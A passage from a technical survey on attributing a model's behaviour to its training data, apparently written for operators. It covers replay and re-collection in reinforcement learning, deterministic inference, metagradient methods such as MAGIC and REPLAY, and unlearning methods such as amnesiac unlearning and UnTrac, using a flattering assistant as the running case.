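The proof uses a model with a single number $\theta$, which is 0 after a normal first round and −1 if the model learns nothing from that round. In the second round, the environment returns a 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and a 0 otherwise, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\gamma$ is a fixed property of the environment. The returned digit becomes the model's final number. In the original run $\theta$ is 0, so both digits are equally likely for any $\gamma$. Removing the first round in a replay doesn't change the final number, because the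 logged digit overwrites $\theta$. But if the second-round data is collected again without the first round, the environment returns a 1 with probability $\sigma(-\gamma)$, which is about 0.88 for $\gamma = -2$, 0.5 for $\gamma = 0$ and 0.12 for $\gamma = 2$. The true effects of removing the first round are therefore +0.38, 0 and −0.38, but the logs and replays can't distinguish these three environments because they contain no information about how the environment responds to a different model.

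Logged data are sufficient under some conditions, the simplest being that the later data do not depend on the model. The correction is then zero, and re-collection gives the replay effect averaged over the data that might have arrived. If the data are also fixed, as with a purchased dataset in a recorded order, the replay and re-collection effects are the same.

Logged data can also suffice when the model influences later data only through its own recorded choices, and the investigator can compute the probability of each choice. Consider reinforcement learning with prompts from a fixed list and an unchanging scoring program. Let $x_k$ be the prompt in round $k$ and $a_k$ the model's answer, with probability $\pi_{\theta_k}(a_k \mid x_k)$. The probability of any logged future without the suspect data is then its original probability multiplied by

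$$\Lambda = \prod_{k=s+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\theta'_k}(a_k \mid x_k)}{\pi_{\theta_k}(a_k \mid x_k)}$$

The probabilities of the prompts and scores cancel, so an investigator doesn't need to know them. The investigator can replay many logs, weight each result by $\Lambda$, and obtain the average for the changed model. This requires that the original model had some chance of giving every answer the changed model might give, and that the investigator can calculate the final output from the original system's data.

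The method still works when customers react to the assistant's replies, as long as the log contains everything they react to. It fails if the model affects later data in a way that isn't logged. For example, a manager might privately test each new version and send difficult customers only to the versions that do well. Rege proves that the log cannot determine the effect if such a dependence is unknown.

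Even where the weighting is valid, it is rarely practical for language models. If removing an update makes each token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more probable, $\Lambda$ for that answer is about 21,000, and if it makes each token 1% less probable, $\Lambda$ is about 0.00004. Over many answers, a few logs would receive nearly all the weight, and an operator normally has only one log.

Replay can also be a good approximation when the learning rate is small. For a two-armed bandit whose choice probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, Rege shows that the maximum gap between the average replay effect and the re-collection effect shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving all the learning rates cuts it to a quarter. But this maximum also grows with roughly the square of the number of remaining rounds, so the guarantee is weaker for an update followed by many rounds. Nobody has established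 a comparable limit for language models.

### Running a re-collection

To re-collect the data after the thirty-first update, the operator loads the checkpoint saved before that update, skips the update, and has the model generate the next week's replies. These replies need new scores because each logged score applies only to the original reply. The operator scores them with a saved copy of the original scoring model, trains on the new data, and repeats the process for every later week. If the original program chose prompts based on the model's performance, it has to choose them again too.

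A second set of runs keeps the thirty-first update and also generates new data after it. The deployed assistant came from only one of the ways training could have gone after that update, so comparing it directly with the re-collected models would mix the effect of the removal with the effect of chance. Five runs in each set, all starting from saved checkpoints, take 90 weekly training runs in total, plus the computing time to generate and score the data.

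Reusing the logged sampling seeds can make the comparison more precise. To pick the next token, vLLM, a widely used program for generating text, draws a random number $q_v$ from an exponential distribution for every token $v$ in the vocabulary and chooses the token with the largest $p_v/q_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives it (Liu and Han, 2026, *Break Step*). Suppose there are two possible tokens, and removing some training data lowers the probability of the first from 60% to 55%. The two models pick different tokens 49% of the time with separate random draws, but only 5% of the time with the same draws. Once they pick different tokens, the rest of their answers can diverge, so the advantage fades over a long answer.

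Each request needs its own seed, because if an engineer gives vLLM one seed for a whole batch, every request receives the same random draws. Liu and Han repeatedly trained StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, on its own text and measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique.

| Seeds | At the start | After three generations |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole batch, reused every generation | 0.981 | 0.152 |
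| One for the whole batch, new every generation | 0.981 | 0.955 |
| One per request, reused every generation | 0.999 | 0.998 |

When requests shared one seed and the run kept reusing it, the same random draws selected the same phrases in many answers at once. Training made those phrases more likely, and the same draws then selected them again. The problem did not occur when each request had its own seed, even though those seeds were reused. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the guide to another text-generation program, also recommends different seeds when reinforcement learning needs several answers to one prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode uses seed 42 by default, so the training program should supply the seeds. If the original run shared one seed across each batch, the re-collection should too, because the shared seed was part of the process that produced the deployed model.

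The logged seeds give only one possible future for each version. To estimate an average, the operator has to repeat both kinds of run with new seeds.

### Generating the same text again

The identity replay now has to cover text generation too. Given the logged prompts and seeds, the original model should reproduce the logged answers. The programs that generate text usually differ from those that train the model, and they often divide the work among GPUs differently, so the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

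*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Unimatch that removes this difference. Where possible, each GPU computes complete results, so the GPUs have no partial sums to add together. Elsewhere, the system adds partial results as whole numbers, as FoldAttention does. In 300 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, the generating and training programs computed bit-identical probabilities for all 16.6 billion response tokens. The unmodified programs computed different probabilities for 88.2% of tokens. A step with Unimatch took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as a step without it. Some earlier methods, which made both programs add in the same order, reduced training throughput by up to 91%.

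These small differences can affect the outcome of training. With the unmodified programs, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by the end, while the Unimatch run reached 36.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but a drop this large could easily hide the effect of a suspect batch.

Unimatch mainly helps re-collection by letting the operator generate the text on a different number of GPUs, or in different batches, without changing the probabilities. Zhu and colleagues guarantee identical results only for the forward pass, which produces the probabilities, so Unimatch does not make the whole run reproducible. Some gradients still depend on how the GPUs divide long texts, so the operator also needs a deterministic backward pass and the same division of work. The GPUs must also give the same bits for each instruction.

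Other software is designed to reproduce entire reinforcement-learning runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes combining SGLang with the training program slime, with an overhead of about 34% for deterministic generation. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a guide for the training program verl, includes a test that compares the rewards of two complete runs bit for bit. This works when the model answers each prompt in a single turn. When the model uses outside tools over several turns, the tools take a different amount of time in each run, so requests reach the text generator in a different order. According to the guide, that order cannot be made deterministic.

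### What nobody can regenerate

An outside service may reply differently to identical requests. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports sending one request to a commercial language model 50 times with the same seed. The first three replies contained three different programs, and only 18 of the 50 programs were fully correct. If such a model scored answers during the original run, its scores may be impossible to reproduce.

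Customers are even harder to replace, because their ratings, and whether they keep using the assistant at all, may depend on its replies. A replay could keep the customers' logged messages and regenerate only the assistant's replies, but a customer's second message may not fit the new first reply. A language model could instead play the customers, which lets the conversation change, but the result then applies to simulated customers and is only as accurate as the simulation.

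The company could also randomly assign real customers to an assistant trained with the suspect update or to one trained without it, then continue training each assistant on its own conversations. This would test how real people respond to the difference, but with this month's customers rather than those of week 32. The company would also be knowingly giving some customers the more flattering assistant.

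### Looking only at the latest round

Much work on attribution in reinforcement learning avoids the feedback by looking at only a short stretch of training. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) studies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that alternates between collecting a set of data and training on it. Each round's data are fixed before training on them begins, so removing one record cannot change the others in that round. The paper uses TracIn's gradient comparisons to score each record's effect on a behavior, such as choosing a certain action or earning more reward.

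Hu and colleagues tested the scores by removing the records that seemed harmful from a single round and retraining from the start of that round. This consistently improved performance on simple control and navigation tasks. Many of the harmful records had badly wrong estimates of how good an action was. Filtering every round this way reached the performance of standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. The scores therefore help improve training, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because they leave out each record's effect on later data.

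With such a short window, the new data respond to the removal for only $L$ rounds, then follow the probabilities they would have had with the suspect data still in place. Setting $L = 0$ gives the expected replay effect, and setting $L$ to the number of remaining rounds gives full re-collection. Rege shows that the error is the sum of the corrections from the omitted rounds. Each correction depends on how much of the change in the weights remains by that round, how strongly the data respond to it, and how much the final output varies with the data. If every round shrinks the change in the weights by a fifth, about 11% of it remains after ten rounds, and a short window may be enough. If every round enlarges it by a tenth, it grows to about 2.6 times its original size over ten rounds.

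Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found that a short window sometimes gave the wrong sign. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, some records appeared harmful over one round but helped over several. They also separately estimated how a record affects training on given data and how it affects which data the model collects next. On two simulated walking and running tasks, they removed subsets of the data, let the model collect new data and retrained it over two rounds. The table gives the LDS of each method's predictions.

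| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| One-round gradient scores (TracIn) | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Effect through training only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Effects through training and new data | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Including the effect on new data barely improved the predictions. This suggests that the effect was small, although with scores near 0.2, even the best method left most of the differences between models unexplained. The feedback also had little time to build up in two rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimated effect through new data stays modest over longer periods under certain conditions. One condition is that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the record. An assistant whose learning rate is reset to a high value every week does not meet this condition, so its operator cannot assume that the feedback is negligible.

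## Estimating many removals by differentiating through a replay

Replaying the history without week 31 tests that week as a whole. To find out which of its thousands of conversations mattered, the operator would need a separate replay for each one. Derivatives can estimate all of these effects together. Each training example is given a data weight, normally 1, that multiplies its loss. A small reduction in one data weight slightly changes the final model, and with it the measured output. The metagradient lists the rate at which the output changes with each data weight, and a computer can obtain the whole list by working backward through one training run. The estimate for removing an example assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as the example's data weight falls from 1 to 0.

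### The first-order formula

Let $t$ number the training steps, and suppose the model used example $z^*$ at step $s$. Give that example the data weight $1-\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon = 0$ is the original run and $\varepsilon = 1$ is the removal:

$$\theta_{s+1}(\varepsilon) = \theta_s - \frac{\eta_s}{B}\Big[\sum_{z\in\mathcal{B}_s}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_s) - \varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z^*,\theta_s)\Big]$$

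Differentiating this step, and then applying the chain rule to each later one, gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{s+1}}{d\varepsilon}=\frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z^*,\theta_s),\qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\varepsilon}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{d\varepsilon}\quad\text{for } t>s$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the average loss on the batch at step $t$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. A later step passes on the shift in the weights (the $I$) and also responds to it, because shifted weights have a different gradient (the $\eta_t H_t$). Following the shift to the end of the run gives the first-order formula of Hara and colleagues:

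$$f(\theta'_T)-f(\theta_T)\;\approx\;\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z^*,\theta_s)$$

Later training usually shrinks the example's effect in directions where the loss curves upward. The effect persists in flat directions, and later steps enlarge it where the loss curves downward.

The run with a single weight, where the Hessian is always 1, makes this easy to check. The weight was 2 when the model reached the batch 8, so the gradient was $2-8=-6$. That step had a learning rate of 0.5, and the one remaining step had a learning rate of 0.25. The formula gives $0.5\times(-6)\times(1-0.25)=-2.25$, exactly the change that the replay without the 8 produced.

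### Why the calculation runs backward

The table applies the formula to all three batches, starting from the last. The sensitivity column shows how much the final weight would change if the weight just after that step were one unit higher.

| Batch | Learning rate | Gradient | Sensitivity | Score | Change in a real replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (third) | 0.25 | 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 8 (second) | 0.5 | −6 | 0.75 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
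| 4 (first) | 0.5 | −4 | 0.375 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Each row's sensitivity is the sensitivity in the row above multiplied by one minus the learning rate in the row above, so no row repeats earlier work. In a neural network, the sensitivity is a vector with one number for every model weight, and the program carries it back from the final step to the first. At each step, the program uses the same vector to score every example in the batch. Working forward from the first step would take a separate pass for every example.

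Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients in ordinary training, can multiply a vector by the Hessian directly, using a small multiple of the compute needed for a gradient. The program therefore never has to construct the Hessian itself, which would have about 49 billion billion entries for a model with seven billion weights. For a run with Adam, the program also carries sensitivities for the optimizer's two running averages.

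The scores match the real replays here because the gradient is a straight-line function of the weight, but summing them doesn't give the effect of removing both examples. The scores for 4 and 8 sum to −3, while a replay without either leaves the weight at 0, a change of −3.75. Training on the 8 halved the 4's contribution, so the 4 contributes twice as much when the 8 is removed. A metagradient describes small changes around the full dataset and contains no information about such interactions.

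### How REPLAY recovers the states in reverse

The backward pass needs the training state at the last step first, then the one before it, and so on, whereas training produces them in the opposite order. Saving everything is seldom possible. A seven-billion-weight model has a state of 84 gigabytes, so a run of 10,000 steps would fill 840 terabytes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, solved this with an algorithm named REPLAY. It saves a few states and recreates the others by running training again from the nearest saved one. For 10,000 steps, with each stretch divided into ten parts, it works as follows:

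1. Run the whole training and save the state every 1,000 steps.
2. Load the state from step 9,000, repeat the last 1,000 steps, and save every 100.
3. Load the state from step 9,900, repeat the last 100 steps, and save every ten.
4. Load the state from step 9,990, repeat the last ten steps, and save every state.
5. Carry the sensitivity back through these ten steps, scoring the examples in each batch.
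6. Delete the ten states, load the state from step 9,980, and do the same for the ten steps before. When a longer stretch runs out, go back up a level and divide the stretch before it.

With $k$ parts per stretch, REPLAY stores at most about $k\log_k(T)$ states at a time and runs the training $1+\log_k(T)$ times. For $k=10$ and $T=10{,}000$, $\log_k(T)=4$, so it needs about 40 states and five runs. Those states would take 3.4 terabytes for the model above. A larger $k$ generally requires more storage but less computing time.

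| Parts per stretch, $k$ | States held at once | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 27 | about 14 |
| 10 | 40 | 5 |
| 100 | 200 | 3 |

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) added another scheme in *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution. Its computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the run, and its storage grows with the square root of that length.

REPLAY depends on the same determinism as an exact replay. If a repeated stretch of training differs from the original, the program differentiates through steps that did not all come from the same run. REPLAY also needs a training program that it can differentiate. According to *dattri-LLM* (2026), which presents a library for training data attribution, this kind of attribution cannot run under OLMo-core, a standard trainer for the OLMo models. The paper's comparison of methods therefore ran it in Bergson's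 own trainer, where the replay's validation loss was within 0.00001 of the reference run's. Even with a difference this small, an operator would still want an identity replay.

### MAGIC and its results against retraining

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) applied REPLAY to the data weights. They kept the seed and the data order fixed, so they predicted how one particular model would have turned out. To test the predictions, they removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the predicted and measured losses had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For LoRA fine-tuning of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, the LDS was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

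The predictions were also about the right size, which the LDS does not measure. The earlier methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. But the comparison puts these methods at some disadvantage, because they estimate the average effect over many seeds and the test used only one.

Quirke and colleagues repeated the test for GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with 400 retrained models and fifty test passages.

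| Method | What it uses from the run | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

SOURCE, Bae and colleagues' method, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each. This avoids nearly all the storage but loses most of the accuracy on this test.

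MAGIC has also worked on a larger model. Quirke and colleagues took a seven-billion-weight model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens that were mostly about biology. They then used MAGIC to score every token for its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the most influential tenth of the tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random tenth was removed.

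The measured output must be differentiable, and the share of flattering answers is not. Bergson works around this by having the model write several answers to each prompt and a second model rate how flattering they are. It then differentiates the log-probabilities of the answers, weighted by those ratings. Averaging over hundreds of prompts still requires only one metagradient, because the average is a single number.

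### The smoothness requirement

When Engstrom and colleagues first applied REPLAY to standard training programs, many metagradients were infinite. Adam is one cause, because it divides by $\sqrt{v}$, and the slope of a square root grows without limit as $v$ approaches zero. Adding a small constant inside the root prevents this.

A finite derivative may still be useless if it is accurate only very close to the original run. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth in the data weights, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the change in the output. For an image classifier, Engstrom and colleagues made training smoother by moving the normalization layers, widening the network and scaling down its final output. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the best ones. An engineer can test smoothness without computing metagradients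 by training three models, one on the original data, one with a small change to the data and one with twice that change. If training is smooth, most of the parameters move in the same direction from the second model to the third as they did from the first to the second.

These fixes change the training program, so a company has to adopt them before a run it may later want to explain. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point was enough to make the rest of training smooth. The data used in those first steps then get no score. This matters less to an operator who only fine-tunes, because the assistant starts from pretrained weights.

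### A whole week can score zero

With Adam, the sum of the scores of all the conversations in a week can completely fail to measure the week's effect. Suppose each weekly run starts with fresh averages, and we multiply the data weights of all its conversations by 0.99. Every gradient shrinks by 1%, so $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both shrink by 1%, and their ratio, which sets the step, stays the same. Apart from the effect of the tiny constants in the denominator, the week's training does not change, and it disappears only when the data weights are exactly zero. The derivative in that direction is therefore about zero, and so is the sum of the scores, even if the week caused all of the flattery.

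The scores in such a week are relative to the week's other conversations, so some conversations will seem to encourage flattery and others to discourage it, even if all of them are flattering. If the averages carry over from the week before, the scores don't cancel exactly, but their sum is still a poor guide.

Differentiating with respect to the week's learning rate avoids the problem. A learning rate of zero leaves the weights unchanged, as skipping the update would, and Engstrom and colleagues give learning rates as an example of a setting that REPLAY can handle. The same backward pass can return a derivative for each of 52 weeks. Each derivative still extrapolates from slightly weakening a week to removing it completely, so the derivatives are best used for deciding which weeks to replay first.

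### Scores for many questions

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each output to be explained individually. Ilyas and Engstrom put the compute for each pass at three to five times that of training the model, so explaining fifty outputs one by one would take as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs. Influence functions, by contrast, take about as long for many outputs as for one.

Wang and colleagues avoid the repeated passes by rearranging the first-order formula. Everything in it except $\nabla f(\theta_T)$ is independent of the question, so a program can compute that part once for each training example and store it. They call the result the example's data value embedding:

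$$e_s(z^*)=\eta_s\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z^*,\theta_s)$$

(The batch loss here is a sum, so there is no divisor $B$.) To score the example for a new question, the program takes the dot product of the embedding and that question's gradient, which is almost instantaneous.

But an embedding has as many entries as the model has weights. At four bytes each, a seven-billion-weight model needs 28 gigabytes per example, or 165 terabytes for the 5,900 examples of the bad-advice dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore compress the gradients. They also replace each Hessian with a sum of products of gradients, $H_t\approx\sum_{z\in\mathcal{B}_t} g_z g_z^\top$, where $g_z$ is the gradient of example $z$. The embeddings then follow from one another, starting with the last batch:

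$$e_s(z^*)=\eta_s\, g_{z^*}-\eta_s\sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{B}_t}\big(g_z^\top g_{z^*}\big)\,e_t(z)$$

An example loses influence when later examples have similar gradients. For instance, an early text on quantum computing matters less if many more follow, because the model could have learned the same things from them.

The replacement suits the loss that language models use, but it isn't safe in general. In the one-weight run, which uses a squared error, it would replace the last step's Hessian of 1 with $5^2=25$. This would change the factor from 0.75 to −5.25 and the score of the 8 from −2.25 to 15.75.

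Embeddings can show how influence varies over a long run. Wang and colleagues computed them for Pythia 410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Examples seen at the very start of training had a large effect on the final model. The effect was small for a long time afterward, then grew toward the end. Choosing better data in only the first 4% of the run gave roughly half the benefit of choosing it throughout.

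Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, keep the exact backward pass but run it fewer times. Let $Y$ be the table of scores, with a row for each question and a column for each training example. It is the product of two matrices:

$$Y=V^\top J,\qquad (Vz)^\top J=z^\top Y$$

The columns of $V$ are the gradients of the questions at the final model, and $J$ describes how the final weights change with each example's data weight. The second equation means that a single backward pass started from any linear combination $z$ of the questions returns the same combination of their rows. If many questions depend on the training data in similar ways, a few well-chosen combinations contain most of the information in the full table.

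The method then estimates each row as the closest combination of the blends it has measured, which takes one more pass per blend, forward through training. Chen and colleagues offer two ways to choose the blends. MAGE prioritizes questions with large scores, which suits an investigator who wants the scores themselves. For predicting the results of removals, SPELL is a better fit because it weights all questions equally. Under their approximations, the LDS for a question is the share of its row's length that the measured blends capture, so capturing three quarters of the squared length gives about 0.87. On an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights, each method beat the existing alternatives at its own task.

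If a backward pass takes as much compute as four training runs, replacing 64 questions with eight blends reduces the total from 256 runs to 32, plus the eight forward passes. An operator who only wants to know about average flattery across the questions doesn't need the eight blends, because the average is already a single blend.

### Where the error comes from

Deng and colleagues compared estimated effects with those of real single-example removals. Earlier methods, including data value embedding, assume plain gradient descent even for models trained with AdamW, and this mismatch caused a large error. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimates and real retraining when the formula follows AdamW and when it doesn't.

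| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Most of the remaining error came from estimating how the weights would change. It grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run, because each step adds its own error to those carried over from earlier steps. Within a batch, the ranking was almost perfect for data from the last few steps, even at high learning rates. Rounding and GPU nondeterminism contributed little. The method of Deng and colleagues builds on data value embedding and probably inherits its simplified Hessian, so part of this error may not affect MAGIC.

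They also derived a warning signal that needs no retraining. For each example, it adds up the estimated error at every later step, using numbers the attribution already produces. On two small classifiers of handwritten digits, the signal had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error. An operator could use it to choose which scores to check first.

### An arithmetic study of long and short windows

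*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on small language models learning a skill from scratch. Half the training text came from the web, and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts, verbal explanations and computer code. The training text included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test used 200 add-then-multiply problems, such as "take 7, add 45, then multiply by 3".

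For a model with 86 million weights, they first differentiated through the entire run of 30,518 steps. The sensitivity grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step going backward. At 0.5%, a number starting at 1 exceeds the limit of the 32-bit format after about 18,000 steps. In the end, 44.7% of the training blocks had no finite score. Clipping the sensitivity whenever it grew too large gave every block a score, but the scores predicted little. The LDS was 0.217 and 0.168 in two runs with different seeds. Each figure is based on only twelve retrained models, so neither is distinguishable from zero, though a moderate correlation is also possible.

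The method worked much better over short stretches of training. For a model with 152 million weights, Lee and colleagues chose four checkpoints, ranging from one where the model couldn't yet solve any of the problems to one where it solved 174. They trained for 100 steps from each and scored only the data in those steps. They then retrained each window 48 times, leaving out a different 1% of the data each time. The median LDS was at least 0.99 in three of the windows and 0.86 in the fourth, where the skill was just appearing. Multiplying the gradients of training and test examples at a single checkpoint takes much less computation, but its LDS was near zero in the windows where they tried it.

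MAGIC seems to reach its limit quickly. In the smaller model, a window of 400 steps had an LDS of −0.08, and a window with batches of 64 blocks instead of 512 had an LDS of 0.08. Smaller batches also meant more steps for the same data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of batch size from that of step count. The successful windows were new continuations on fresh data, with batches of 512 and a constant learning rate, whereas the original run of the larger model used batches of 64. These windows are weak evidence that MAGIC could score a 100-step stretch of that original run.

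Even accurate rankings held only for the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks with another seed, batch size or optimizer, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was at most 0.09. General claims about these blocks would require averaging over seeds. The formats of the most helpful blocks were more consistent, with worked examples and single facts making up more than twice their normal share of the top 5% in run after run.

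Worked examples were just as common among the most harmful 5%, but filtering them out for that reason would have been a serious mistake. In separate training runs from the checkpoint where the skill was appearing, the model solved no test problems when all the worked examples were removed, and 148 when the same amount of random data was removed. Both formats had average scores near zero, which Lee and colleagues attribute to wide variation between blocks. Because they trained with AdamW, the scores in a window would also tend to cancel, as they do in a weekly update. An average score near zero did not mean that a format was unimportant.

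### When to run the replay anyway

For a single suspect, a removal replay is the better choice because it takes at most one pass through the remaining history, while MAGIC takes the equivalent of three to five and gives a less certain answer. The derivative is worth computing when there are many candidates, for instance if the operator has traced the flattery to week 31 and wants to know which of that week's conversations to blame. Scoring them against the assistant in service means differentiating through ten weekly updates, which takes as much compute as 30 to 50 weekly runs. Testing 5,000 conversations one at a time would take 50,000 weekly runs.

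Ten updates of 370 steps make 3,700 steps, far more than the windows that worked in the arithmetic study. Fine-tuning a pretrained model at a low learning rate may work over longer windows, and MAGIC's best results come from such runs, but the operator can't assume it will. A first attempt that takes less compute is to score the conversations by their estimated effect on the assistant at the end of week 31. To check these scores, the operator can remove a few dozen random subsets of the week's conversations, retrain that week each time, and compare the predicted changes with the measured ones. If the LDS is high, the ranking is good enough for choosing candidates. This check covers only that week, that measure of flattery and removals of about that size.

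The operator should then remove the highest-ranked conversations together in an exact replay through week 40, and compare the result with the results of placebo removals of the same size. The replay also accounts for how the conversations interact and how much of their effect survived the nine later weeks, both of which the scores leave out. If the replay's result differs from the scores' estimate, the replay's result is the correct one for this model.

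Data with a low score may still have influenced the model. Two redundant groups of conversations can both score near zero, because slightly reducing either one changes almost nothing. The derivative also holds fixed the choices that the program made in the original run. In a mixture-of-experts model, it keeps each token with its original expert, although removing the data could send the token to another. It also does not account for an automatic rule that skipped an update in the original run but would not have done so without the data. A replay makes all of these choices again with the changed weights.

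## Targeted unlearning as a cheaper test

Unlike exact replay and metagradients, which depend on a record of the training run, targeted unlearning usually starts from the finished model. The operator of the flattering assistant changes the deployed model to undo what it learned from the thirty-first update, then measures the rate of flattery again. If the rate drops sharply, the update looks responsible.

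Targeted unlearning usually takes far less computing time than a replay, but it gives the right answer only if the unlearned model behaves like the model an exact replay without the update would produce. Most unlearning methods were designed for other purposes, such as deleting personal data on request or removing dangerous knowledge, so this match needs to be checked.

### Subtracting the logged update

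The most direct method takes the suspect batch's update back out of the weights. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, call this amnesiac unlearning. During training, the program saves the change in the weights at each step and notes which examples the batch contained. To remove the data used at a set of steps $S$, the engineer subtracts the saved changes from the final weights:

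$$\theta_{\text{sub}} = \theta_T - \sum_{s\in S}(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s)$$

In the run with a single weight, the batch 8 moved $\theta$ from 2 to 5. Subtracting that update of 3 from the final 3.75 gives 0.75, but the replay without the 8 ended at 1.5. The subtraction removes too much because the last step, which moved the weight a quarter of the way toward 0, had already undone a quarter of the update. The error is larger for older data. Subtracting the first batch's update lowers the final weight by 2, while a replay without that batch lowers it by only 0.75. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that later updates would have been different if the earlier batch had been missing.

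Subtracting single steps is even less accurate with Adam, because its running averages spread each batch's gradient over many steps. At the usual settings, subtracting the suspect batch's step leaves about nine tenths of that batch's contribution in the later steps.

Both this problem and the storage are minor for a whole weekly update that starts with fresh averages. The difference between the checkpoints before and after week 31 is the sum of that week's steps, so the engineer can subtract it from the current weights in seconds. Saving all 370 steps separately would take about 10 terabytes for a model with seven billion weights. The nine later weeks of training remain a source of error either way.

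Graves and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, they removed one class by subtracting the updates from about 6% of the batches, and the model immediately became unable to recognize it. Accuracy on the other classes also fell, then recovered after a little more training. In another test, they used an attack that guesses which examples were in a model's training data. It identified 97% of the targeted examples before the subtraction and none afterward. These results show that the model lost the data, but not that it matches a model trained without that data. The baseline that Graves and colleagues call naive retraining was the old model trained further on the remaining data.

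### Gradient ascent on the suspect data

Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, propose a method named UnTrac that needs no saved updates. UnTrac starts from the finished model and reverses the usual training step, moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the suspect data:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta_{i-1})$$

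The suspect data's score is the resulting change in the loss on a set of test examples.

In the one-weight run, the final weight is 3.75 and the gradient on the 8 is $3.75-8=-4.25$. One ascent step with a step size of 0.5 gives 1.625, close to the replay's 1.5. With a step size of 0.25 it gives 2.6875, which makes the effect of the 8 look less than half as large as it was. A step size of about 0.53 would give exactly 1.5, but the engineer would have to run the replay to know that. Taking more steps doesn't solve the problem, because the ascent has no natural stopping point. At a step size of 0.5, the second step takes the weight to −1.56 and the third to −6.34.

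Language models have the same problem. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, compared Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the invented authors in TOFU, with a version retrained without some of the data. The retrained model gave the removed answers a wide range of probabilities, depending on how well the remaining data explained them. Gradient ascent instead pushes them all as low as it can. In one example, the original model gave a log-likelihood of −0.007 to its own answer, −1.00 to the retrained model's answer, which named a made-up book, and −1.50 to the word "keen" repeated. Minimizing likelihood therefore favors gibberish over the answer of a model that never saw the data. Because gibberish contains no flattery, an operator who counts only flattering answers could wrongly conclude that the update caused the flattery, when unlearning had just broken the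 assistant.

### Unlearning the behavior and watching the data

UnTrac needs a separate run of gradient ascent for each suspect dataset. Isonuma and Titov also propose the inverse, UnTrac-Inv, which unlearns the test examples once and then measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset. The operator would make the assistant unlearn a set of flattering replies, then check which weeks' conversations it now predicts worse.

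For a single small step, the two directions give nearly the same score. If $z$ is a training example and $y$ a test example, then

$$\mathcal{L}\big(y,\theta+\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)\big)-\mathcal{L}(y,\theta)\;\approx\;\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(y,\theta)^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)\;\approx\;\mathcal{L}\big(z,\theta+\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(y,\theta)\big)-\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

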